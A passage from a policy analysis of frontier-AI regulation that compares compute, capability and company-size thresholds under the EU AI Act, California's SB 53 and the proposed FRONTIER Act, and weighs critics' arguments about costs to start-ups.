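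Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. The Commission questioned both companies even though they had signed the code.

In an open letter that month, The Future Society and other campaign groups asked EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the means to check those declarations, including the compute figures. The compute threshold needs such checks as much as the evaluations do, because a developer that understated its training compute could avoid notifying the Commission.

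### Changing the 10^25 threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology. The Commission can raise or lower it through a delegated act, a type of regulation that does not require a new law. It can also add benchmarks, which would give developers a clearer idea of what counts as a high-impact capability. The July 2026 amendments left the threshold at 10^25.

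*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites one proposal for revising the EU's compute threshold, a framework by Erben and colleagues for defining, measuring and updating it. Ansari is concerned that the threshold does not count the computation a model uses after training, when it reasons longer about a problem or tries it many times.

Companies disagree about the compute threshold mainly in their proposals for American law. Anthropic favours 10^25 FLOP, while Google would start at 10^26 and move to a test of dangerous capabilities. The European Commission's power to designate models as posing systemic risk already allows for part of Google's idea. But to designate a model below the EU threshold, officials must first discover that it is dangerous, and its developer has no duty to run the systemic-risk evaluations that might show this.

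## Start-ups, investors and open-source developers

American state laws exempt small companies from most of the duties they place on large developers, but investors and trade associations still object on start-ups' behalf. They argue that compliance costs more, relative to revenue, for a small firm, and that a fixed compute threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. They also worry about the effect on businesses that build on open-weight models, and many would rather punish harmful uses of AI than regulate its development.

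David Sacks, a venture capitalist, is the most prominent of these critics. He was the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026 and still co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Start-ups have not always agreed with the people who speak for them, for example on California's SB 53.

### Who took sides on SB 53

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11, 2025, hearing, lists the organizations that had registered a position on the bill. The table shows the main business groups and some of the companies.

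| Position | Companies and business groups |
|---|---|
| Support | Anthropic, Elicit, Scorecard, Depict.ai, Eon Systems |
| Oppose | BSA, Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association, Silicon Valley Leadership Group |
| Oppose unless amended | California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet, Insights Association |

Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Hugging Face do not appear among the supporters or opponents of SB 53, although all three had written to Wiener or to legislators about SB 1047 a year earlier. Their absence doesn't mean they supported SB 53, but they had less reason to fight it because Wiener had dropped the shutdown requirement and the liability rules that worried them most.

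The list gives no reasons for the small companies' support. The law probably placed no burden on them, since few firms of their size could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and one that did would not have the full duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Still, the list shows that some small AI companies backed a law that investors described as a threat to start-ups.

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, a technology lobbying group, sent Wiener a joint letter that attacked the revenue threshold. They wanted the bill to "focus on model risk, not developer size", and cited DeepSeek as a small company with an influential and potentially risky model. They also quoted the expert group that Newsom had convened, which cautioned against thresholds based on a company's general size. The experts thought such thresholds could miss important developers and cover established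 companies in other industries that were only trying out AI.

The groups had a fair point about risk, but removing the revenue threshold would have made the law harder on start-ups. A small company with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations would have had to publish a safety framework and risk assessments, as Google does. The change also would not have covered the DeepSeek models of the time. DeepSeek trained V3, which uses 37 billion parameters on each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a thirtieth of California's threshold.

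The letter makes more sense as a complaint from large developers, who would have the full duties while a smaller rival with an equally capable model would not. Several of its other objections concerned duties that only large developers have. The groups thought sending the state a quarterly summary of internal risk assessments was unnecessary, and feared that hackers might steal it. They also objected to a penalty of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

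### Fixed costs and delays

The cost of complying with a safety law depends only partly on a company's size. A developer with 50 employees and one with 50,000 both need lawyers to interpret the law and specialists to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. If this work costs $2 million a year, a company with $20 million in annual revenue would spend 10 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $100 billion would spend 0.002 percent.

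Sacks made this argument on November 30, 2026, after Amodei called for federal legislation. He said better-funded companies could absorb the costs more easily and might gain an advantage over smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He had gone further in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture here means persuading the government to adopt rules that one company can easily meet and its competitors cannot.

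Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, publicly defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Amodei gave a fuller answer in August 2026, quoted at length in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to write proposals that would slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or applied only to the most advanced models.

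SB 53 supports Amodei on this point. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its penalties for missing documents or unreported incidents apply to large frontier developers, for whom $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A start-up that grows past $500 million in revenue takes on many new duties at once, but it gets some warning because the threshold applies to the previous calendar year's revenue. By then the $2 million in the example would be 0.4 percent of its revenue. A small developer that belongs to a large company is less likely to qualify for the exemption, because its affiliates' revenue also counts.

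Kahn accepted that big companies comply more cheaply, but noted that San Francisco has food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist. It is less useful for judging the burden of AI rules, because a restaurant doesn't have to hire biosecurity experts or wait months for the results of a new kind of test.

Sacks also worried about delays. He compared a federal AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", which would put the United States at a disadvantage to China. A queue would be especially hard on a start-up with one product and a year's worth of cash, since it might have nothing to sell in the meantime, while Google could keep selling its existing models.

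However, none of the three state laws makes a developer wait for approval, and Anthropic's June framework would apply only to companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. The risk of queues is therefore a good reason to exempt small firms from any approval system, but a weaker one to oppose testing the largest developers, though they too would lose sales during a delay.

### Sacks's objection to the 10^25 threshold

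On October 17, 2026, the day after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, Sacks asked on X whether the bill's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP still marked the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but warned that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In his November 30 remarks, he said the leading models used roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

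*Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an outside estimate that roughly supports Sacks's comparison. It puts a leading 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 130 times the threshold. But according to Anthropic, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the threshold. Sacks's comparison is therefore about right for the largest models but misleading for most of the others Anthropic sells. Raising the threshold to 10^27, where he puts the frontier, would exempt nearly all of Anthropic's models.

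His prediction that the bill would "eventually" cover much of Silicon Valley depends on the falling price of computation. SB 1047 sets minimums of 10^26 operations and $100 million. At that price, 10^25 operations cost $10 million. If the price then halved every two years, the same training would cost $2.5 million after four years, and many venture-funded start-ups could pay for it. Their models would also be further behind the leaders. The LessWrong post projects a leading model of 2 × 10^28 FLOP for 2028, 2,000 times the 10^25 threshold.

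The argument is strongest against a rule that uses compute alone, as the EU's does. A European start-up could fall under the systemic-risk duties simply because chips became cheaper, unless the Commission raised the threshold or accepted that its model was an exception. But better algorithms might make even such a model dangerous.

The condition on revenue or research spending in Anthropic's June framework limits this problem. If Congress kept it, cheaper chips alone would not bring an ordinary start-up under the rules. Sacks's "most of Silicon Valley" would then be an exaggeration, though he would be largely right if Congress dropped the condition during negotiations.

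Dollar thresholds also become outdated. Kahn cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. If other AI companies grow even a fraction as fast, many more will pass $500 million within a few years. These companies would have the money to comply, unlike a start-up caught by a compute threshold.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change the definition of a covered developer, and with it the threshold, by regulation. The final version leaves any change to legislators. This protects start-ups from an official who might suddenly lower the threshold, a danger Andreessen Horowitz saw in SB 1047, but it also means that nobody can quickly raise a threshold that has begun to cover harmless models. The FRONTIER Act should suit start-ups better, because it lets officials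 raise the threshold but not lower it.

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that raising the compute threshold would have addressed Sacks's objection but made Anthropic's draft look even weaker to safety advocates, whose criticism had already put the company on the defensive.

### Start-ups that build on open-weight models

Rules on developers affect many start-ups that do not train a large model from scratch. Sacks gave two examples on the *All-In* podcast in July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Thinking Machines, founded by Mira Murati, both further trained the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on their own data. Sacks noted that American companies can run such a model on their own computers without sending any data to China.

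Critics wanted to label Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft, and his immediate concern was that this would stop American companies from building on them. But his examples also show why start-ups watch the rules on developers closely. A start-up that modifies a model might inherit the original developer's duties, or the original developer might stop publishing its models to avoid legal risk.

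SB 53 mostly removes the first danger, because it counts only the computation a developer has itself used or intends to use. A start-up that added 10^24 operations to a model someone else had trained with 2 × 10^26 would not be covered. The EU's one-third rule usually has the same effect.

In their letter on SB 53, the trade associations sought similar protection for the original developer. They asked legislators to make clear that the bill's duties did not cover models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified, arguing that otherwise nobody would know who was accountable. But with both protections in place, a dangerous modified model might be nobody's responsibility. In the example above, the start-up would be exempt because it had used too little computation, and the original developer because someone else had changed the model.

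SB 1047 dealt with this by requiring the original developer to take reasonable care that modified copies were safe. A lighter rule could require the developer to test, before release, how easily others could remove the safeguards, but impose no duties for changes the developer could not have foreseen. This would make publishing a very large model more expensive but would spare the start-ups that build on it the added expense.

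### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight developers also object that they cannot control a model once people have downloaded it. This argument, familiar from the dispute over SB 1047, is much weaker against SB 53, which requires very little control after release. A large developer must describe how it protects "unreleased model weights", so deliberately publishing the weights does not break that rule. The developer must report serious incidents that it discovers, but does not have to track every copy.

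A power to block releases would be harder on open-weight developers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can release it to a few customers, watch for trouble and withdraw it if necessary, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. An open-weight developer has to decide once, before it has seen how the public uses the model. Because officials could not reverse a mistake, they would have good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety from that developer. A testing law could therefore delay open models longer than closed ones, even if it never mentioned open weights.

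Sacks wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks himself considered it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei replied to such criticism that he wanted rules to "leave room for open-weights models" and address their specific risks, but he did not specify the rules. He also argued that open models only partly prevent a concentration of power, because training and running them still takes a lot of computing power. A start-up that downloads a large model for free may still have to rent chips from Google or Microsoft to run it.

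### Liability instead of approval

Investors' preferred alternative is to punish harmful uses of AI, as Andreessen Horowitz proposed in 2024. Honest start-ups would have no upfront compliance costs, but the threat of prison may not deter a terrorist, and punishment comes only after people have been harmed.

In September 2026 Sacks proposed a different remedy that puts more responsibility on developers. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought it necessary, but to stop asking for an antitrust exemption and for an approval process that would replace product liability. He believed that lawsuits and market pressure already gave developers enough reason to be careful, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). From December 9, 2026, the EU extends strict product liability to standalone software, so someone harmed by a defect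 need not prove that the maker was careless.

It is odd for start-ups to welcome this remedy. In 2024 Y Combinator objected to SB 1047 partly because it would have made developers liable for the misuse of their models. Product liability also has no exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Google could pay a $50 million judgment from a few hours' sales, but the same judgment would bankrupt most start-ups.

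Bankruptcy also limits what liability can prevent. A company with $20 million in assets that causes $1 billion in damage can pay only 2 percent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to spend on safety. This matters less for ordinary defects, because a company or its insurer can usually pay for the damage. Sacks's reliance on lawsuits is thus reasonable only if catastrophes with mass casualties are unlikely. He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

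A law can also require approval of models and still leave developers liable. According to Mowshowitz, Cimino said that Anthropic's draft bill preserved state common law on liability, so a developer whose model had passed its tests could still be sued. Sacks's complaint about replacing product liability applies better to the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in early 2026 than to Anthropic's draft.

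Even without a testing law, start-ups are exposed to improvised restrictions like those on Anthropic's models in June. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called his measures worse than anything Biden had proposed. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model can lose access to that model overnight and has no standing in the dispute.

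Sacks himself accepts some rules. He told Bloomberg in September that the United States should have transparency and audit standards, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). He had recently questioned the independence of METR, which evaluates frontier models. Illinois law already requires transparency and audits for large developers.

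## Researchers on whether training compute is the right trigger

Sacks objected mainly to where Anthropic had set its compute threshold. Researchers disagree about the more basic question of whether training compute should decide whom a law covers. Neither side thinks training compute measures danger accurately. Its defenders say that officials need a figure they can know before a model exists, and that no other figure works as well. Its critics say that developers keep finding ways to make models more capable without using more of it. In December 2026, Anthropic's disclosure about the training compute of its Claude models gave the critics strong new evidence.

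### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their case on scaling laws, the regular relationships measured between the computation used to train a model and its loss. Loss is a measure of the model's errors in predicting text. More computation lowers the loss, and a model with a lower loss is usually better at other tasks too. A more capable model carries more risk because criminals can do more with it and more people rely on it. Each of these links has exceptions, so the connection between computation and risk is weaker than any single link.

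Heim and Koessler therefore want to use the threshold only as a first filter, and to make companies spend enough on understanding the risks of the models it picks out. Officials could also require every developer above the threshold to take some precautions, as long as developers could drop any that proved unnecessary. They think most rules on AI should not depend on training compute at all.

In October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that a law relying only on measured abilities would be expensive, because it would require testing every new model to find the dangerous ones. If developers released 1,000 models a year and a full set of tests cost $200,000, testing them all would cost $200 million, mostly for models that nobody expects to be dangerous. If a compute threshold limited testing to the 20 largest, the total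 would be $4 million, paid by companies that could afford the training. Transformer accepted that a threshold would miss some dangerous models, but thought that catching them would not justify the expense to start-ups.

The article proposed setting the threshold above the computation used for GPT-4 and below the amount expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model in the new generation, and officials would restrict a model only if its test results justified it. If the whole generation proved harmless, officials could raise the threshold and wait for the next one. The proposal depends on leading models arriving in generations, each trained on a similar scale. Transformer pointed out that GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly equal abilities and had taken similar amounts of computation.

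It also doubted that developers would hide a large training run, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of fraud, but it does not address a developer that obeys the law and builds an equally capable model with less computation.

### Hooker's doubts and the case for covering companies

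The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute was a questionable proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised some relevant problems but had misjudged what thresholds were for and how existing rules used them. Their reply is stronger on the proxy problem than on obsolescence. A threshold can still work as a first filter if it catches some harmless models, because the tests that follow will clear them. But if it becomes obsolete and dangerous models start to fall below it, developers won't have to test those models.

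Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for the Carnegie Endowment before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They did not object to using proxies, which are common in law, but noted that no research had found models trained with more than 10^26 operations especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 had chosen that figure mostly to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

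The next important model, OpenAI's o1, did not fit that plan. OpenAI released it in September 2024, having trained it by reinforcement learning to reason about a question before answering. It beat other leading models at mathematics and at coding, a skill that matters for cyberattacks. It is disputed whether SB 1047 would have covered o1. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below the threshold but outperformed many frontier models in both subjects. Within months, o1-mini's successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both.

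These models show that a developer can build a model that is among the best at a potentially dangerous skill without a very large training run. They do not show that o1-mini was dangerous, or that a small model could lead in every skill. A law that covered large developers rather than individual models would have applied to o1-mini, because OpenAI was one of the largest developers in the world. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend this approach, with coverage based on a developer's total yearly spending on AI research or on computation. They expected frontier development in the United States to involve only five to ten firms.

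They also thought training compute would become harder to define. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, so someone must decide whether to count the repeated work. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, its training never ends. A company might use a covered model to discover a better design, then use that design to train a new model below the threshold. Legislators could settle each of these cases, but two states might settle them differently, so the same model could be a frontier model in only one of them. Developers close to the threshold would have a reason to choose the most favourable counting method, and officials would have to audit their training records to catch them.

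### Better algorithms

Developers regularly find ways to get the same ability from less computation, for example through better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year's time. After two years the figure would be

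10^26 ÷ (6 × 6) ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

which is below the European threshold as well as the American one. Meanwhile the largest training runs have been getting bigger. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. The table shows what a legislator would have to do to a threshold of 10^26 if both trends continued.

| Years from now | To keep covering models of the same ability | To keep covering only the largest models |
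|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

After two years the two figures differ by a factor of almost 600. A threshold that stays at 10^26 then covers models that are no longer near the frontier and leaves out models as capable as those it was meant to cover. In a 2025 commentary on California's plans, LawAI called an error in both directions "a truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible, result".

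How much harm this does depends on what the first round of tests found. If developers test every model above 10^26 operations this year and find nothing dangerous, a model that reaches the same level two years later with 2.8 × 10^24 operations is probably harmless too, so little is lost if nobody tests it. But suppose the tests show that this year's models can help someone make a biological weapon. Two years later, many more developers could afford to build such a model, and none would have to test it. Transformer deliberately set this problem aside because its article was about detecting a dangerous ability when it first appears, not controlling it once it has spread.

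The sixfold figure is also an average, and savings may differ with model size. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of four in a run of 10^25. If many improvements work like this, developers with small budgets gain less than the average suggests, and would need more than 2.8 × 10^24 operations to catch up. Thresholds would still go out of date, but more slowly than the table implies.

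Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, which adjusts for these improvements. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, using methods six times as efficient as those of a chosen base year, would have an effective compute of 3 × 10^26. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would cover this model if it counted effective compute, but not if it counted only the operations used. They consider effective compute a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. Regulators would need to know how efficient each developer's methods were, and developers keep those methods secret.

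### Ability that the count leaves out

Some techniques improve a model's abilities after the main training run with very little extra computation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a model pre-trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. When they wrote, including the computation used by these techniques would barely have raised the model's total. However, the estimates are for the largest gains, and developers can apply the same techniques to models above the threshold, so the techniques alone do not make small models as capable as large ones.

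Reinforcement learning has since made post-training much larger. By July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers thought post-training took 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, and many expected the share to rise. It therefore matters more which operations a law counts. If pre-training uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations and post-training makes up a fifth of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26. California's law would cover this model because it counts both stages, while Heim and Koessler's method would leave it out because it counts only pre-training.

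Including reinforcement learning in the compute count solves only part of the problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that many in the industry expected frontier developers to rely increasingly on powerful forms of reinforcement learning that needed much less computation than pre-training. An operation used for reinforcement learning may therefore add more ability than one used for pre-training, though both count equally under the law.

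Training compute does not include the computation a model uses each time it is run. A reasoning model gives better answers when it has longer to work on a problem, and some researchers think that with enough time it can perform like a far larger model. Transformer suggested that laws might also take this computation into account. But the user often decides how much to use. The same model might work for ten seconds for one customer and a week for another, so the developer has no single figure to report before release.

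Developers can also derive a small model from a large one by distillation, by pruning (removing the parameters that matter least) or by quantization (storing the parameters less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware). The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) says all three methods can preserve much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026 when it adopted California's wording.

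Exempting a small distilled model from testing matters less when the same company also made the large model it was distilled from. If the large model is above the threshold, the company has already had to test it, and the small one is unlikely to have a dangerous ability that the large one lacked. The gap in testing is wider when another company does the distilling. That company may not copy the original's safeguards, and it has no duty to test the result if its own training run was small.

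### Anthropic's models below the threshold

Until late 2026 this debate relied heavily on outsiders' guesses, because leading developers rarely published their training compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, then reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic later clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong. The totals are therefore not low because reinforcement learning was left out.

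Under laws with a 10^26 threshold, a model can be among the most capable in the world and still not be a "frontier model". Its developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it under SB 53 or the New York and Illinois laws. A company that had trained only models below the threshold would not be a frontier developer, even with $50 billion in revenue.

Anthropic is probably still covered. Kaplan wrote about most of its models, not all of them, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, thought that Mythos and Fable were probably trained with more than 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and frontier developers must have a safety framework. But the duties for each new frontier model would apply only to the largest Claude models, and many customers would be using the others.

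If Nesov is right about Mythos, a threshold of 10^26 would have caught the clearest example so far of a model with a dangerous ability, so the threshold has worked better than Kaplan's statement first suggests. Kaplan's statement shows that models below the threshold can have leading ability, which undermines Transformer's assumption that the most advanced models would also be the largest. It does not show that any of the smaller models posed a catastrophic risk.

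Nesov also estimated how long the threshold might keep working. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and training methods have since become about three times as efficient, a developer would now need about 10^26 to build an equally capable model. That is right at the American threshold, so another similar gain in efficiency would put such a model well below it. The European threshold would cover the model for longer.

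Kaplan said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Nesov had guessed that one group of Claude models took the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train, and he halved the figure after the disclosure. Such errors show that outsiders can learn little about training compute from a model's price and speed. Heim and Koessler's claim that a cloud provider can verify a developer's count does not depend on such estimates, because the provider knows how many chips the developer rented and for how long. A company that trains models in its own data centres has no such provider, so officials would need access to its records.

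Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years, but he also called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers use it to try out ideas, and most of those experiments do not count towards the training compute of any model on the market. A developer with enormous computing resources can therefore discover methods that let it train its next model with little compute. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to look at a company's total spending on computation, which would include the experiments.

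### Capability tests and company size

The most direct alternative to a compute threshold is to define frontier models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI consult industry, write a definition based on the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. The definition would apply regardless of how a developer achieved those abilities, so it would cover a small distilled model that could help with a biological weapon and exempt a large, inefficient one that could not.

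But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that an important purpose of regulating frontier AI is to learn about dangers before they are obvious, and a law that applies only after a dangerous ability is proven cannot serve that purpose. Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. A reasoning model that fails a hacking exercise in ten minutes might succeed in a day, so a developer that wanted to avoid regulation could give its model less time. A law would have to specify the time, tools and skill that testers must use, and all three requirements would need revising as models changed.

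Recommendations that Newsom published in November 2026 call for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and for independent safety testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators applied the testing to every company, small developers would face the expense that Transformer warned about. Some filter would still be useful, if only to decide which models need the most demanding tests.

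Versions of SB 1047 tried to combine the two approaches by covering any model with abilities similar to those of a model above the compute threshold. Transformer called this "a bit of a fudge" but thought it acceptable in such a fast-moving field. The rule would have covered the Claude models that Kaplan described, if someone had compared them with larger ones. But a developer may not know whether its model is similar enough until it has finished training.

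In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, so it avoids the problem in the table above. It also requires no judgement about what counts as help with a weapon. However, Kaplan noted that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which accounted for much of o1's skill. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable. Pachocki meant his limits as a way for companies to pace themselves, and legislators would need that common test before using them to decide what a law covers.

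Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal best handles models below the compute threshold. A law that covers any company spending $1 billion a year on AI also covers o1-mini and the smaller Claude models, without anyone counting operations. It can also deal with dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of valuable research secrets or an employee sabotaging a safety system. Financial regulators have long supervised whole companies similarly, because banks and insurers change their products faster than officials can write rules for each one.

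A threshold based on company size has the opposite weakness, because it can miss capable models from smaller companies. A laboratory that spends $300 million a year would be exempt under a $1 billion threshold even if it built one of the most capable models in the world. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and the price of computation stays the same, a training run that costs $300 million now would cost $50 million next year, so more laboratories could afford it. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

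Bommasani and colleagues accepted that every threshold was imperfect, and their warning about company size concerned general measures such as revenue. A threshold based on AI spending avoids part of that problem but does not help with small laboratories. To cover them, a law would need a second trigger that could apply on its own, such as a compute threshold or the power to designate a model.

The American state laws use revenue only to decide how heavy the duties are, so an efficient company with large revenue avoids the duties if its training runs are small enough. Letting a high level of AI spending trigger the duties by itself would cover such companies without also covering start-ups. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would also help, but going by Ho and colleagues' estimate, one year of algorithmic progress would undo more than half of the change.

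California's Department of Technology will have to consider such changes in its first yearly recommendations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets these criteria fairly well and capability tests meet them poorly, so the department has a legal reason to keep a compute threshold even if it finds that compute is now more weakly linked to ability. A spending threshold would also meet the criteria well, since a company knows its budget in advance and an accountant can check it. But the department can only recommend changes, which SB 53 leaves to the legislature. LawAI warned in 2025 that provisions for updating thresholds would probably be cut from California's AI bills unless legislators championed them.

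## Which companies each threshold covers and what compliance costs

Sacks and the trade associations say that rules on frontier AI will burden small firms. Whether they are right depends on what criteria, besides a large training run, a law uses to decide which companies it covers. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to companies that also meet a revenue test. Under Anthropic's June framework, companies can meet the test through either revenue or research spending, and the EU has no company-size test. The FRONTIER Act has the most elaborate criteria.

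### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a frontier developer as any company, whatever its size, that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Two higher tiers depend on the total revenue and AI spending of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of every month. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, companies in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

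| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
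| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter a tier with heavier duties. A laboratory that had spent $6 billion over three years and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. Congress could close this gap by requiring developers to meet only one of the two thresholds. Large companies outside AI, such as supermarket chains, would still be exempt because the tiers cover only companies that have trained a frontier model.

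The spending figure covers development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however a company's accountants classify the money, so it is hard to evade. But spending on safety tests can also push a developer into a tier with heavier requirements. Casper and colleagues proposed leaving such work out of the count to avoid this.

The federal bill's "large" tier begins at about $17 million in annual revenue and $333 million in annual AI spending, averaged over three years. Its revenue threshold is much lower than California's, so the two laws can classify the same company differently. Suppose two companies have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The first has $20 million in annual revenue and spends $350 million a year on AI, so it would be "large" under the federal bill but have only basic duties in California. The second has $600 million in annual revenue and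 spends $200 million a year on AI, so it would have full duties in California but fall in the lowest federal tier.

Congressman Scott Franklin said the bill would spare "smaller innovators", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is true for nearly all start-ups, because few will train a model above 10^26 operations. A start-up that does must report on each model and include any risk assessments made under its safety framework. However, a company in the lowest tier does not need a framework, so it might have no assessments to include.

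The bill requires the Commerce Department official in charge to review the thresholds at least every two years, so that they cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. The review must take better algorithms into account. But the official could only raise the thresholds. After Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models, an official following these instructions might well want a lower compute threshold, and would have to ask Congress for it.

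Congress could still change all of this. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, was pushing for a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### Four invented companies

Four invented companies show how these tests work in practice. All of them offer their models in both the EU and the United States.

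- A big laboratory earns $6 billion a year from AI and has a model above 10^26 FLOP.
- A research laboratory has no revenue, spends $2 billion a year on AI research and has a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.
- A start-up earns $60 million a year and publishes the weights of a model it trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
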